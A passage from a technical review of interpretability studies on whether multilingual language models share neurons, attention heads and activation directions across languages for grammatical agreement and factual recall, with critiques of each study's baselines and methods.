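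Unrelated English phenomena give an even higher baseline. Averaged over the seven models, agreement units overlapped by 5.7% to 8.2% with units for other phenomena. They overlapped by 13.3% with units that respond when a noun or verb is replaced by one that is unsuitable but grammatical. These averages are not strictly comparable with figures from Gemma alone. Even so, an overlap of 2.22% is weak evidence that English and Chinese share anything specific to agreement, and the evidence for English and Russian is modest.

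When units were selected separately from two halves of the data for the same phenomenon, the two sets shared 83% of their units in English, 66% in Russian and 82% in Chinese, so noisy selection does not explain the low figures.

Kryvosheieva and colleagues also compared subject–verb agreement in 90 languages using MultiBLiMP. Czech and Serbo-Croatian shared 71.8% of their units, whereas Tamil and Breton shared none. Among 57 languages with complete grammatical descriptions, those with more similar syntax shared more units.

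Some of this trend may come from measuring at the last token. In verb-final languages, the last token is on or just after the verb, but in English many words can follow the verb. Two languages with the same word order could then share units because the model is measured at a similar point relative to the verb. Measuring at the verb in every language would test this.

### Neurons for facts

Zhao, Yoshinaga and Oba (2024), in *Tracing the Roots of Facts in Multilingual Language Models*, studied facts in mBERT using the queries from mLAMA. For each fact that mBERT got right, they compared the value of every neuron at the gap in the query with its average over other facts of the same relation. They treated the 50 neurons that deviated most as the fact's representation. Across 30 languages, the average Jaccard similarity was 0.24, or about 19 shared neurons out of 50. For English and Chinese it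 was 0.21, or about 17.

Two random sets of 50 neurons would share fewer than one on average, since mBERT has 12 layers with at least 768 neurons each. But some neurons vary widely regardless of the fact, so they would often be among the 50 that deviate most. A better baseline would compare the English neurons for one fact with the Chinese neurons for a different fact of the same relation. Zhao and colleagues report the averages without such a baseline.

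The examples suggest that whether languages share neurons depends on the fact. For a query about where William Pitt the Younger worked, neuron activity in English resembled that in German, and activity in Indonesian resembled that in Malay, but the two pairs differed. The answer is presumably "London", which all four languages spell the same way, so its spelling does not explain the difference. Averaged over facts, however, the overlap between languages did not follow geographic proximity.

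Zhao and colleagues call a fact independent if mBERT represents it with different neurons in different languages. If the neurons are similar, the fact is shared if the model learned it from text in each language, or transferred if it learned it from text in another language. To separate these two cases, they searched the Wikipedia text in each language for a passage that contains both the fact's subject and its object. If mBERT got a fact right in a language with no such passage, they treated the fact as a candidate for transfer.

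Many candidates for transfer were easy to guess. "Sega Sports R&D is owned by Sega" contains its own answer, and the name Go Hyeon-jeong suggests that the person speaks Korean. Excluding these left some candidates in languages such as Albanian, Slovenian and Galician. One was that *Crime & Punishment* originally aired on NBC. Even this smaller set may be too large, because a search for exact strings misses facts written with inflected names or alternative spellings. Transfer of facts in mBERT therefore seems limited, as Zhao and colleagues conclude.

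Chen, Cao and colleagues (2023), in *Journey to the Center of the Knowledge Neurons*, reported what they call language-independent knowledge neurons. They studied mBERT and mGPT, a GPT-type model for 61 languages, with English and Chinese queries from mLAMA. Their scoring method, integrated gradients, raises a neuron step by step from a baseline value $w'$ to its actual value $\bar{w}$ and adds up the effect on the probability $F$ of the right answer:

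$$\text{score} = (\bar{w} - w') \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(w' + \alpha(\bar{w} - w')\big)}{\partial w}\, d\alpha$$

If a neuron's activation goes from 0 to 2 and the probability rises by an average of 0.1 per unit, the score is 0.2. For each language, Chen and colleagues kept the neurons that scored above a certain fraction of the highest score, then selected the neurons kept in both languages. Most of these were in the last one or two layers.

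The intersection does not show how many neurons were found in only one language, and Chen and colleagues report neither the percentage of neurons that overlapped nor the overlap expected by chance. Instead, they tested the shared neurons by suppressing and amplifying them. For each operation, they divided the average change in the probability of the target fact by the change for an unrelated fact, then added the two ratios. An edit that affected both facts equally would score 2.

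| Neurons edited | English, mBERT | English, mGPT | Chinese, mBERT | Chinese, mGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared neurons | 2.4 | 2.5 | 7.2 | 8.9 |
| Neurons found in the other language | 2.1 | 2.4 | 2.3 | 2.4 |
| Each language's neurons in turn | 3.8 | 4.3 | 4.1 | 3.7 |

The shared neurons had a clear and specific effect on the Chinese facts, but in English they scored only slightly above 2. Neurons found in one language had almost no specific effect in the other. The unrelated facts also involved a different relation, so a neuron that promotes city names in general could score well on capitals without storing any particular one.

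In *One Mind, Many Tongues* (2024), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, Cao, Chen and colleagues object that the earlier study used one query per fact in each language, although the neurons a method selects can change with the wording. They built a set of 7,849 facts in seven languages with several wordings for each query, and accounted for how much a neuron's score varied between wordings and languages. Many of the selected neurons were again in the last few layers, and altering them affected the facts in various languages. But *Multilingual Knowledge Editing with Language-Agnostic Factual Neurons* (2024), which selected neurons by tracking their activity in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2-7B, found more shared neurons in both the middle layers and the last layer.

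### Why the studies disagree

| Study | Models | Languages compared | Selection | Overlap | Uniform chance level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stańczak and colleagues | mBERT, XLM-R | 43 | 50 dimensions of the last layer, by probe | About 20% | 6.5% in mBERT |
| Mueller and colleagues | mBERT, XGLM | English with French, German and Dutch | 30 neurons, by effect on the verb | Significant in XGLM, mostly not in mBERT | 0.3% in mBERT, 0.1% in XGLM |
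| Kryvosheieva and colleagues | Gemma 3 4B | English with Russian and Chinese | Top 1% of dimensions, by response to errors | 10.0% and 2.2% | 1% |
| Zhao and colleagues | mBERT | 30 | 50 neurons, by deviation from other facts | About 39% (Jaccard 0.24) | Below 1% |
| Chen and colleagues | mBERT, mGPT | English and Chinese | Integrated gradients above a threshold | Not reported | Not reported |

Even within one model, the overlap found can depend on how neurons are selected. In mBERT, Stańczak and colleagues found significant overlap for number in 40% of language pairs, while Mueller and colleagues found hardly any for agreement. Both results can be right, because a dimension in the last layer may encode number without affecting the verb, and number may be easier to read elsewhere than from the neurons in earlier layers that do affect it.

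A looser threshold automatically raises the overlap between languages, which reaches 100% once the selection includes every neuron. Loosening the threshold also makes the selection less specific. When Kryvosheieva and colleagues zeroed the top 5% of units in English instead of the top 1%, accuracy fell by 15.2 points, but zeroing a random 5% lowered it by 12.7 points.

Mueller and colleagues suggest that GPT-type models share more neurons across languages than BERT-type models because they process text from left to right. This explanation remains a guess, since the comparison uses only one multilingual model of each type, and the two also differ in size and training data. GPT-type models also differ from one another. *Linguistic Neuron Overlap Patterns to Facilitate Cross-lingual Transfer on Low-resource Languages* (2025) cites earlier evidence that similar languages may not share many neurons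 in BLOOM. Overlap can also change during training, which *Cross-Lingual Generalization and Compression* (2025) tracks in BLOOM.

Some neurons respond to the language of the text regardless of the task. *Language Arithmetics* (Gurgurov, Trinley et al., 2025) identified such neurons for 21 languages in Llama-3.1-8B and three other models by finding neurons often active in only one or a few languages. These neurons were concentrated in the later layers, and Swedish and Danish shared 290 of them, about three quarters of each language's set. A neuron that promotes Scandinavian words will raise the probability of the right answer to almost any Swedish or Danish query. It could therefore be mistaken for a shared fact neuron and inflate the apparent overlap between related languages.

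How much this distorts a study's results depends on what the study compares. Minimal pairs keep the language constant, so a neuron that only signals "Swedish" has the same value in both sentences and drops out of the comparison. Integrated gradients with a baseline of zero give that neuron full credit. Chen and colleagues instead build their baselines by masking one word of the same query at a time, which should remove part of the problem.

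Neurons can also respond to the answer word. Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, applied the integrated-gradients method to English grammar in BERT and found one neuron for "this" and "that" and another for "these" and "those", just as the method had found neurons for facts. They argue that such neurons hold patterns of word use, not knowledge. A neuron in a late layer that promotes the token "Paris" would appear to store a fact about France in English, French and German, because the name is spelled the same in all three. Comparing English with Chinese is a stricter test because most names look different, although Zhao and colleagues found that similar activity in these two languages often went with shared tokens such as "Google".

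Low overlap can also occur when two languages share a representation. Suppose a model represents plural subjects in English and Italian with the same direction, spread almost evenly over 1,000 dimensions. Small differences between the test sentences then determine which 20 dimensions rank highest in each language, so the overlap can be close to chance. Two halves of the English data would also select different dimensions. Kryvosheieva and colleagues found the opposite in Gemma, so an evenly spread representation probably does not explain why English and Chinese shared so few units in that model.

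## Interventions on grammatical agreement and sentence structure

A model can use the same direction in its activations for two languages even if different neurons rank highest in each. To test this, researchers can take a direction that marks plural subjects in English, add it while the model processes Spanish, and see whether the Spanish verb changes. If it does, the direction is interchangeable between the two languages.

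### One attention head for English and Spanish

Ferrando and Costa-jussà (2024), in *On the Similarity of Circuits across Languages*, ran this test on Gemma 2B, a small open model from Google. In their English sentences, a clause separates the subject from its verb. When a sentence begins "The executive that embarrassed", the verb after the clause should be "has", and when the subject is "executives", it should be "have". They built Spanish sentences in the same style.

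Activation patching identified the same heads in both languages. Information about the subject's number reaches the final position mainly through head 7 of layer 13. (The agreement head in Pythia-1b has the same index by coincidence.) In layer 17, one head supports the correct verb in both languages and another works against it.

Ferrando and Costa-jussà then found that the direction along which the layer-13 head's outputs vary most across sentences separates singular from plural subjects. A neuron in the same layer's MLP responds to this direction. Its activation is positive after plural subjects, which promotes "are" and "were", and negative after singular subjects, which promotes "is" and "has".

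When Ferrando and Costa-jussà added the English direction to the head's output in Spanish sentences with a singular subject, the model switched to plural verbs. Subtracting it in sentences with a plural subject produced singular verbs. In one example, the ten most likely next tokens included the singular forms "era", "es" and "fue" before the intervention and the plurals "son" and "eran" after it, while words such as "de" and "en" stayed on the list. They report no comparison with a random direction of the same size, but general damage to the head would not explain the result, because adding and subtracting had opposite effects.

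This is the reverse of the earlier toy model, in which one head wrote English and Italian number along different directions. In Gemma, English and Spanish share the signal for number, but not all of the neurons that turn it into a verb form. The MLP in layer 17 contributes more in Spanish, and one of its neurons is active only after plural subjects, when it promotes plural verbs in several languages other than English, such as French "ont" and Italian "avevano".

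Gemma 7B and Gemma 2 2B also each have a single head that writes the subject's number along one direction. In Gemma 2 2B, the English direction reversed the model's preference in Spanish sentences with plural subjects but only weakened it in those with singular subjects. Ferrando and Costa-jussà do not claim that the result extends to other model families or more distant languages.

### Copying and inflecting verbs in English and Chinese

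Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *The Same But Different*, compared English and Chinese on the earlier John-and-Mary task, which works the same way in both languages, and on a second task, which works differently in each. They used 50 sentences per language to measure how often each attention head in BLOOM-560M made a large contribution.

The frequencies for English and Chinese had a correlation of 0.72. As a control, Zhang and colleagues compared the English name task with an unrelated English task about past tenses and found a correlation of 0.48. The name task therefore uses similar heads in both languages, although some of the similarity comes from heads that are active in many tasks. The shared heads also have the same roles in both languages. Some detect the repeated name, others suppress attention to it, and others copy the remaining name.

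Zhang and colleagues found nearly the same steps in two separately trained models, GPT-2 for English and a Chinese-only model with the same architecture. These models share no weights, so finding the same steps in two languages does not show that a multilingual model uses the same components for both. The evidence for sharing in BLOOM is that the same heads carry out the steps in both languages. The signals between those heads may still differ by language, as Franco and colleagues found on this kind of task.

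The second task uses sentences such as "Now I walk. Yesterday I also walked". The verb changes form in English, but the Chinese version repeats the same word. In Qwen2-0.5B-instruct, a small model from Alibaba, several heads in layer 21 copy the verb or promote related words, and removing them harmed predictions in both languages. Two heads in layer 19 promote past-tense forms. Removing them raised present-tense verbs by an average of 83 places in the English ranking but moved the correct Chinese verb by fewer than five.

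Removing the MLPs in the last few layers had an even clearer effect, cutting English accuracy from about 97% to 47%, which is no better than guessing between the two verb forms. The share of prompts where the right verb is the model's top prediction, a stricter measure, fell from 58% to 18% in English but only from 25% to 24% in Chinese.

These late MLPs are clearly necessary for English past tenses, but the contrast with Chinese may reflect the difference between inflecting a verb and repeating it, rather than a difference between the languages. English verbs such as "put", which have the same form in the past, would help to separate the two explanations, but Zhang and colleagues used only regular verbs.

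### Grammatical features in a sparse autoencoder

A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, which makes it hard to alter one grammatical property without disturbing others. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites an activation vector as a sum of directions from a large learned list:

$$\mathbf{x} = \mathbf{b} + \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{v}_i + \boldsymbol{\epsilon}(\mathbf{x})$$

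Each direction $\mathbf{v}_i$ is a feature, and $f_i(\mathbf{x})$ is how strongly it is active. The vector $\mathbf{b}$ is the same for every input, and $\boldsymbol{\epsilon}$ is the reconstruction error. Training reduces this error while keeping most of the $f_i$ at zero, so that each feature ideally stands for one thing, such as the presence of a plural noun.

In *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on the middle layer of Llama-3-8B, a model trained mostly on English text, and of Aya-23-8B, which Cohere designed for 23 languages. They also trained a linear probe on Universal Dependencies sentences for each language and grammatical property, such as plural number. They estimated how much each autoencoder feature affected the probe's output and kept the 32 with the largest effects.

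Two languages shared up to about 21 of their 32 features, which is half of all the features in either set. One feature was among the most influential in all 15 languages with grammatical gender. The two models gave mostly similar results, so Aya's more balanced training text seems to have made little difference.

Different properties shared an average of 13.9% of their multilingual features, which suggests that most of the overlap between languages does not come from general-purpose features. Singular number and masculine gender shared 40.6%, probably because many languages mark both with a single word form.

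Removing every feature that ranked highly in at least two languages lowered the accuracy of the Llama probes to 61%. Removing only the most multilingual quarter of these features lowered it to 64%. But Brinkmann and colleagues chose this quarter partly by the strength of each feature's effect, so the selection explains part of the large drop. The drop also concerns only the probes, not what the model writes.

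Brinkmann and colleagues tested the model's own behaviour by having Llama translate between English, French, German and Turkish while they held one feature at a multiple of its highest observed value. This was often enough to change one property of the translation, such as its tense from present to past, and it rarely altered other properties. Some properties barely responded. Extreme values sometimes produced nonsense, and the researchers had to tune the strength for each property and language. Some features with a large effect on a probe had little effect on what the model wrote.

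The translation results support interchangeability in a rough sense, since the same direction can change the output in several languages, but usually only at values the model would not reach on its own. Boguraev and colleagues object more broadly that sparse autoencoders also find interpretable features in untrained networks, and that different training runs yield different features. The autoencoders were also trained mostly on English text, which may affect the results. An autoencoder trained on little Turkish will probably learn few features specific to it, and may represent Turkish activations with features learned from English. Brinkmann and colleagues checked that their autoencoders reconstruct other languages well, but this does not rule out such a bias.

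### Patching attention heads in 29 languages

Case studies of two languages cannot show whether sharing depends on grammar, but two larger studies from August 2026 address this question. Gidi and colleagues patched the attention heads of six models from the BLOOM, Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, using the "Conjugation of the verb" prompts. The verb changes in the tested contrasts in 24 of their 29 languages, but not in Chinese, Danish, Norwegian or Swedish. In English, it changes only when one of the two subjects is third person singular.

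Gidi and colleagues score each head in two ways. Minimal-pair recovery is the recovery formula from the singular/plural example, applied to logit differences averaged over the prompts. Target-logit recovery, the measure that also covers languages such as Chinese, is the average rise in the logit $L$ of the correct ending $y$ over $n$ prompts:

$$M_{\text{target}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(L^{(i)}_{\text{patched}}[y] - L^{(i)}_{\text{corrupted}}[y]\right)$$

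The table uses invented logits for the Spanish endings in "él habla" (he speaks) and "yo hablo" (I speak), where "-a" is the ending to restore.

| Run | Logit of "-a" | Logit of "-o" | Minimal-pair recovery | Target-logit recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Él" prompt (clean) | 6 | 2 | | |
| "Yo" prompt (corrupted) | 3 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| "Yo" prompt, head A patched | 5 | 7 | 0.25 | 2 |
| "Yo" prompt, head B patched | 5 | 9 | 0 | 2 |

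Head B makes both endings more likely, so it has nothing to do with choosing between them, yet its target-logit recovery is as high as head A's.

Gidi and colleagues compare two languages by correlating the absolute values of their scores across all the heads in a model. Among languages with agreement, the average correlation for minimal-pair recovery was 0.59. It ranged from 0.50 for restoring the first person plural in place of the third to 0.69 for restoring the second person singular in place of the first. Individual comparisons varied widely, with a standard deviation of 0.32. Correlations were lower and more variable with target-logit recovery, as expected if that measure also picks up heads like head B.

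The 0.59 correlation is hard to interpret without a control task. Zhang and colleagues found 0.48 between two unrelated English tasks, though with a different model and measure. Gidi and colleagues got noisier results with rank correlation, which gives weak heads as much influence as strong ones, so the languages probably agree mainly on a few strong heads.

Dropping the minus signs hides whether a head helps or hinders. Suppose three heads score 0.6, −0.3 and 0.1 in Italian but 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 in Finnish. Without the signs, the correlation between the two languages is 1, even though the second head supports the correct ending in Finnish and opposes it in Italian. With the signs, the correlation is 0.65.

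### Languages with and without agreement

In every model family, head scores were more similar between two languages with agreement than between a language with agreement and one without. Similarity was also fairly low between two languages without agreement. Gidi and colleagues conclude that models use the same heads for languages that require the same grammatical operation.

Noise could produce some of the same pattern. If the verb does not change, swapping the pronoun may hardly affect the verb's logit, leaving little for a patch to restore. Most heads' scores would then be close to zero and vary at random, so they would correlate poorly with anything. Comparing scores from two halves of the Chinese prompts would show how noisy they are, but Gidi and colleagues do not report this comparison.

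English offers a better test because the language and the prompt frame stay the same. In all six models, the English head scores were more like those of languages with agreement when English had to change the verb, as between "I walk" and "she walks". The shift was largest in Gemma and BLOOM. Across the languages with agreement, the average minimal-pair similarity is 0.59 both for the contrasts where English changes the verb and for those where it does not, so the former are not simply more alike in every language. Noise could still explain the shift, since English contrasts without a verb change also leave little to restore.

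The 20 highest-scoring heads in each language also differed in where they attended. The table gives their average attention percentages just before the model predicts the ending.

| Heads chosen by | Languages | Pronoun | Infinitive | Rest of the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal-pair recovery | With agreement | 28.8 | 2.3 | 68.9 |
| Target-logit recovery | With agreement | 29.1 | 2.4 | 68.5 |
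| Target-logit recovery | Without agreement | 17.7 | 6.1 | 76.2 |

In languages with agreement, the heads attend more to the pronoun, which determines the verb ending, while in languages without it they attend more than twice as much to the infinitive. This fits the earlier suspicion that some of these heads copy the verb from the prompt, at least in Chinese.

When a head ranked in the top 20 for two languages with agreement, its attention profiles in those languages had an average similarity of about 0.93. Gidi and colleagues take this as evidence that the heads play the same role in both languages. But a profile consists of only three numbers, and the last is nearly always the largest, so high similarity is easy to achieve. The researchers present the average profiles of languages with and without agreement as clearly different, yet these have a correlation of 0.97. Individual heads vary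 more than these averages, so the two figures are not directly comparable. A fairer baseline would be the similarity between different heads in the same language.

Further tests suggest that the shared pattern comes from pretraining. In BLOOM, the similarity between languages generally rose over 300,000 training steps, while instruction tuning had no consistent effect on any of the five models tested. Similarity also did not rise steadily with model size.

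The study covers only attention heads, although the clearest difference between English and Spanish in Gemma 2B was in the MLPs. Its similarity scores may therefore overstate how much of the whole mechanism two languages share. Its grammar-book prompts also do not show whether the same heads handle agreement in ordinary sentences.

### Learning a direction in one language and using it in another

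Boguraev and colleagues use distributed alignment search to find the English direction that they then try in Italian. The method learns a direction $a$ of length 1 using the swap given earlier. The swap replaces $b$, the activation from one sentence of a minimal pair, with $b + (s \cdot a - b \cdot a)\,a$, where $s$ is the activation from the other sentence. Suppose $a$ is (1, 0), a singular sentence gives $b$ = (−2, 5) and its plural counterpart gives $s$ = (3, 1). The result is (3, 5), with the first number taken from the plural sentence and the second unchanged. Training adjusts $a$ so that the swap makes the model predict the plural verb as reliably as possible. They train a separate direction for each language, layer and position in the sentence, using 100 steps of four pairs each.

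In the cross-language test, $a$ comes from English, but $b$ and $s$ come from Italian sentences. If plural subjects had high values along the direction in English and low values in Italian, the swap would still give an Italian singular sentence the value of an Italian plural one, and the verb would change correctly. The test therefore shows that both languages use the same axis, but not that plural has the same sign in both. Ferrando and Costa-jussà did test the sign, because they added a vector from English that had to push Spanish verbs towards the plural.

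Boguraev and colleagues measure the effect of a swap with a score called Odds. It combines how far the swap raises the probability of the new verb with how far it lowers that of the original verb:

$$\text{Odds} = \log\left(\frac{p_{\text{after}}(\text{are})}{p_{\text{before}}(\text{are})} \times \frac{p_{\text{before}}(\text{is})}{p_{\text{after}}(\text{is})}\right)$$

If the probability of "are" rises from 0.1 to 0.5 and that of "is" falls from 0.6 to 0.2, Odds is the natural logarithm of 5 × 3, or about 2.7. A swap with no effect scores 0. Max Odds is the highest score any layer reaches at a given position.

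They tested their three constructions, including pronoun gender ("James lied because he"), in fifteen languages and four models: mGPT and tiny-aya-base, which their developers trained to be multilingual, and the 1B and 3B versions of Llama 3.2. In every model, construction and position, directions transferred significantly better to other languages than to either control (unrelated answer words or a different construction).

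When the answers changed from "is" and "are" to "has" and "have", number directions still transferred significantly better to the new answers than to either control. For the "what she saw" sentences, transfer to new answers was mostly not significantly better than transfer to unrelated words. Boguraev and colleagues point out that only seven languages were available, and that very high scores within each language make transfer look smaller. The evidence that these directions capture more than the answer words used in training is therefore weaker for the "what she saw" sentences than for number.

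A trained search may find a direction that controls the output even though the model does not normally use it. The controls only partly address this, because they apply an existing direction to unrelated words. Training a new direction to make "man" lead to "dog" and "men" to "run" would show how well the search can do on a meaningless task. Transfer between languages offers some protection, since a direction that depends on an accidental feature of English sentences is unlikely to work in Bulgarian.

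The cues for pronoun gender also differ between languages. The Chinese sentences use titles equivalent to "Mr" and "Mrs", the Japanese and Korean ones attach titles to the names, and the Russian verb changes with the subject's gender. Grammar also does not strictly require "he" after "James lied because", since "she" could refer to someone else. A transferable direction for pronoun gender may therefore represent whether a person is male or female rather than a grammatical rule.

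### Grammatical distance

Boguraev and colleagues then examined which languages transfer best to each other. They measured typological distance by comparing syntactic properties from lang2vec, a database of language descriptions. They used a regression to estimate how distance affects Max Odds, accounting for differences between models and between languages. The table shows how much Max Odds changes when distance increases by one standard deviation.

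| Construction | First position | Second position | Third position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number agreement ("The man – near – the cabinet") | −0.58 | −0.56 | −0.43 |
| Pronoun gender ("James – lied – because") | −0.46 | −0.32 | −0.50 |
| "I know what she saw" ("what – she – saw") | −0.54 | −0.78 | −1.04 |

Every effect was negative and significant, so directions transferred better between grammatically similar languages. Language family predicted transfer less well. Transfer within a family was significantly stronger than transfer in general at some positions for number and gender, but never for the "what she saw" sentences.

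The size of the gradient is less certain than its sign. Boguraev and colleagues do not say whether the regression excludes tests of a direction in its own language. Such tests have a distance of zero and high scores, so including them would make the effect of distance look stronger. This could matter most for "what she saw", which has the highest within-language scores and covers only seven languages.

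The regression also cannot isolate grammar as the cause, because grammatical distance was correlated with shared tokens and shared word origins. The same gradient could appear if the directions work merely because the model links words to their translations, since those links may be closer between similar languages, although Boguraev and colleagues argue that the gradient counts against this explanation. The test with "has" and "have" is better evidence that the number directions are not tied to particular words.

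They had also expected smaller models to share more, because such models have fewer parameters, but model size had no significant effect overall. At some positions in the number and gender sentences, distance mattered slightly more in the larger models. With only four models, which also differ in training data, neither result is strong evidence about the effect of size.

### Training data and hub languages

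If models learn a grammatical direction mainly from the languages most common in their training data, directions from those languages should transfer best to others. Boguraev and colleagues tested this in mGPT, estimating the amount of training text in each language from the number of documents in that language in a large web corpus. For each language, they calculated outgoing transfer (how well its directions work in other languages) and incoming transfer (how well other languages' directions work in it). A hub is a language with high values for both.

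| Correlation | Number agreement (12 languages) | Pronoun gender (13) | "What she saw" (7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training text and outgoing transfer | 0.18 | 0.63 | 0.36 |
| Training text and incoming transfer | 0.25 | 0.77 | −0.06 |
| Outgoing and incoming transfer | 0.70 | 0.89 | 0.44 |
| Training text and hub score | 0.23 | 0.72 | 0.20 |
| Grammatical closeness to the other languages and hub score | 0.59 | 0.85 | 0.75 |

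The hub score is the average of outgoing and incoming transfer. In all three constructions, it was more closely related to grammatical closeness than to the amount of training text, which Boguraev and colleagues conclude has little effect.

The table supports a weaker conclusion. For pronoun gender, the correlation of 0.72 between training text and hub score is statistically significant with 13 languages. For number agreement, the correlation of 0.23 across 12 languages is compatible with a true value from about −0.4 to 0.7. Boguraev and colleagues call these correlations suggestive because they rest on so few languages.

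Which languages count as hubs also depends on the sample. Most of the languages are European, so a typical European language will be close to many others. A sample with more East Asian languages might have different hubs. In the pronoun gender results, much of the correlation with closeness could come from Chinese, Japanese and Korean if they are distant from the rest and transfer poorly.

### The same heads and the same axis

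The five studies test different senses of transfer, so a result from one cannot simply confirm another.

| Study | What the researchers compared | Sense of transfer | Main comparison or control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ferrando and Costa-jussà | Heads, neurons and one head's number signal | Same place, same role, interchangeable | Other words among the top predictions |
| Zhang and colleagues | Activity and roles of heads and MLPs | Same place, same role | An unrelated English task |
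| Brinkmann and colleagues | Autoencoder features | Interchangeable, with tuned strength | Overlap between different properties |
| Gidi and colleagues | Scores and attention of patched heads | Same place, and a coarse test of role | Languages without agreement |
| Boguraev and colleagues | A learned direction | Interchangeable, apart from sign | Unrelated answers and other constructions |

Gidi and colleagues cover many languages but do not test whether a head's output in one language would work in another. Boguraev and colleagues do test a signal in this way, but they do not identify the heads that write it. Ferrando and Costa-jussà link a head to the signal it writes, but only for English and Spanish.

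The two larger studies both use Llama-3.2-3B, so researchers could connect their findings within that model. They could take the heads that matter for agreement in several languages and check whether those heads' outputs lie along the direction that controls the verb. They could then add that signal from one language to another, as Ferrando and Costa-jussà did, to check the sign as well.

Such an experiment should include more varied sentences. Africa (2025), in *Identifying a Circuit for Verb Conjugation in GPT-2*, selected attention heads one by one until they came close to the full English model's accuracy. For the simplest prompts, such as "Alice" followed by "walks" or "walk", 12 of the 144 heads reached 65%, compared with 70% for the whole model. When the prompts also varied in tense, negation, pronouns and other properties, 125 heads reached 80%, compared with 100% for the whole model.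 Africa warns that the search may miss heads that matter only in combination. Some of the added prompts also test tense instead of agreement, so the counts are unreliable. Still, heads found with one simple sentence frame may be only a small part of what the model uses in ordinary text. Two languages could share those heads and still differ in how they handle harder sentences.

Languages may also divide a grammatical property differently. English distinguishes singular and plural, while Arabic also has a dual for exactly two. Boguraev and colleagues acknowledge that such a difference could disrupt transfer, and that their method would not reveal how the model represents the extra category.

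The twelve languages they use for number agreement are all Indo-European. Gidi and colleagues include Estonian, Finnish, Hungarian and Turkish, but test only whether the same heads matter. Among these studies, only the translation experiment by Brinkmann and colleagues, which included Turkish, provides evidence from outside Indo-European that a number signal works across languages.

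## Interventions on factual recall

Completing "La capital de Alemania es" requires three pieces of information: the country, the requested property, and the language of the answer. Subject–verb agreement depends mostly on the subject's number. Because factual recall has more parts, two languages could share some of them and not others. The main studies find that languages share the middle of the process, but differ on whether the model determines the answer or the output language first.

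### Causal traces across languages

Fierro and colleagues compared English with ten other languages in three models, using facts from mParaRel that each model gets right. XGLM (7.5 billion parameters) and EuroLLM (9 billion) are GPT-type models. mT5-xl (3.7 billion) has an encoder that reads the whole query and a decoder that writes the answer, drawing on the encoder's output through cross-attention.

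For causal tracing, they added noise to the subject as Meng and colleagues did. They restored MLP or attention outputs in windows of 12% of the layers, because a single layer usually contributes little. They measured logits because probabilities exaggerated the importance of some tokens. The table compares the results with those for GPT-2 XL in English.

| Model | Early site (MLPs at the subject) | Late site (end of the prompt) | What writes the answer |
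|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, English only | Early and middle layers | Attention | Mainly attention |
| EuroLLM | Early layers | Attention and MLPs | MLPs in most languages, attention in English |
| XGLM | None, even in English | Attention and MLPs | MLPs in most languages, attention in English |
| mT5-xl | All encoder layers | Attention and MLPs | Mainly cross-attention |

The traces were very similar across languages within each model and differed more between models. Fierro and colleagues' traces show the early site in only two of the three models, although they describe it as consistent across models. The third model, XGLM, lacks the site in English as well, so its absence is not evidence of a difference between languages. The comparison omits Japanese, Hebrew and Persian for XGLM and EuroLLM because those models got too few facts right in these languages.

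In the last column, a component counts as writing the answer only if its output, translated into vocabulary words, has the model's final answer at the top. MLPs might repeat what attention has already retrieved, so Fierro and colleagues checked whether attention had written the same answer in an earlier layer. In most languages other than English, it had not.

In *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025) ran causal tracing on four larger models: Aya-23-35B, Gemma-2-27B, Llama-3.1-70B and Mixtral-8x22B. They asked for the capitals of countries in English, German, Dutch and French, and found that the traces generally peaked in similar layers across the languages. This extends the finding that factual recall is localised in the same place across languages to bigger models, but only for one relation and four related languages. Many of the names are also spelled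 alike in all four languages, so the models sometimes received nearly the same input.

Schut and colleagues point out two difficulties with such comparisons. The same name can have a different number of tokens in each language, so they used rules of thumb to line up the traces. Models also give higher probabilities to answers in some languages, and disrupting those answers takes more noise. They therefore ensured that the noise pushed the answer's probability below a set threshold in every case, which partly addresses the earlier concern that equal noise may disrupt languages unequally.

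### An English last token in a Spanish query

Causal traces show where information matters but not what it is. In all three models where Fierro and colleagues blocked attention, the last token depended on the subject mostly in later layers, as in English GPT models, but it depended on the rest of the query throughout the layers. Blocking attention did not identify the information either, because the rest of the query carries both the relation and the language.

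To separate the two, they copied the vector at the last token of an English query into the same layer of another query and let the computation continue. For example, the source might be "France's capital is" and the recipient "La capital de Alemania es". Both ask for a capital, and the answer shows what the copied vector contributed.

| Answer | Country from | Output language from |
|---|---|---|
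| Berlín | Spanish query | Spanish query |
| Berlin | Spanish query | English query |
| París | English query | Spanish query |
| Paris | English query | English query |

Intervening on each layer in turn often produced "Berlin". "París" accounted for less than 9% of cases in every model and language. This suggests that the last token specifies English before it contains the answer. If it first held Paris in a language-neutral form, "París" should have been common.

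Next, they used a recipient query about the same country but with a different relation, "El idioma oficial de Francia es" (the official language of France is). In XGLM and EuroLLM, copying a vector from the middle layers often produced "París". The relation now came from the English query, while the output language still came from the Spanish one. It is unlikely that the vector already contained Paris, which could also explain this answer, because "París" was rare with the query about Germany.

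Patching between two English queries shows when the answer reaches the last token. Copying the last token's vector from "The capital of France is" into "The language spoken in Germany is" produces "Berlin" if the vector holds only the relation, and "Paris" once it holds the answer. "Berlin" was the most common output in the middle layers, and "Paris" in later ones. In XGLM and EuroLLM, the relation therefore arrives first, then the output language, then the answer.

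The next table gives the percentage of query pairs that produced the two telling answers, labelled with the French and German examples.

| Recipient's language | "Berlin", XGLM | "Berlin", EuroLLM | "Berlin", mT5 | "París", XGLM | "París", EuroLLM | "París", mT5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 26.0 | 34.2 | 21.5 | 18.0 | 41.7 | 0.8 |
| Vietnamese | 34.4 | 16.1 | 20.2 | 9.1 | 3.9 | 1.0 |
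| Turkish | 16.4 | 25.4 | 26.2 | 36.4 | 56.9 | 2.9 |
| Russian | 51.4 | 63.5 | 36.1 | 64.8 | 61.7 | 6.3 |
| Korean | 47.1 | 75.7 | 32.3 | 41.3 | 71.4 | 2.4 |
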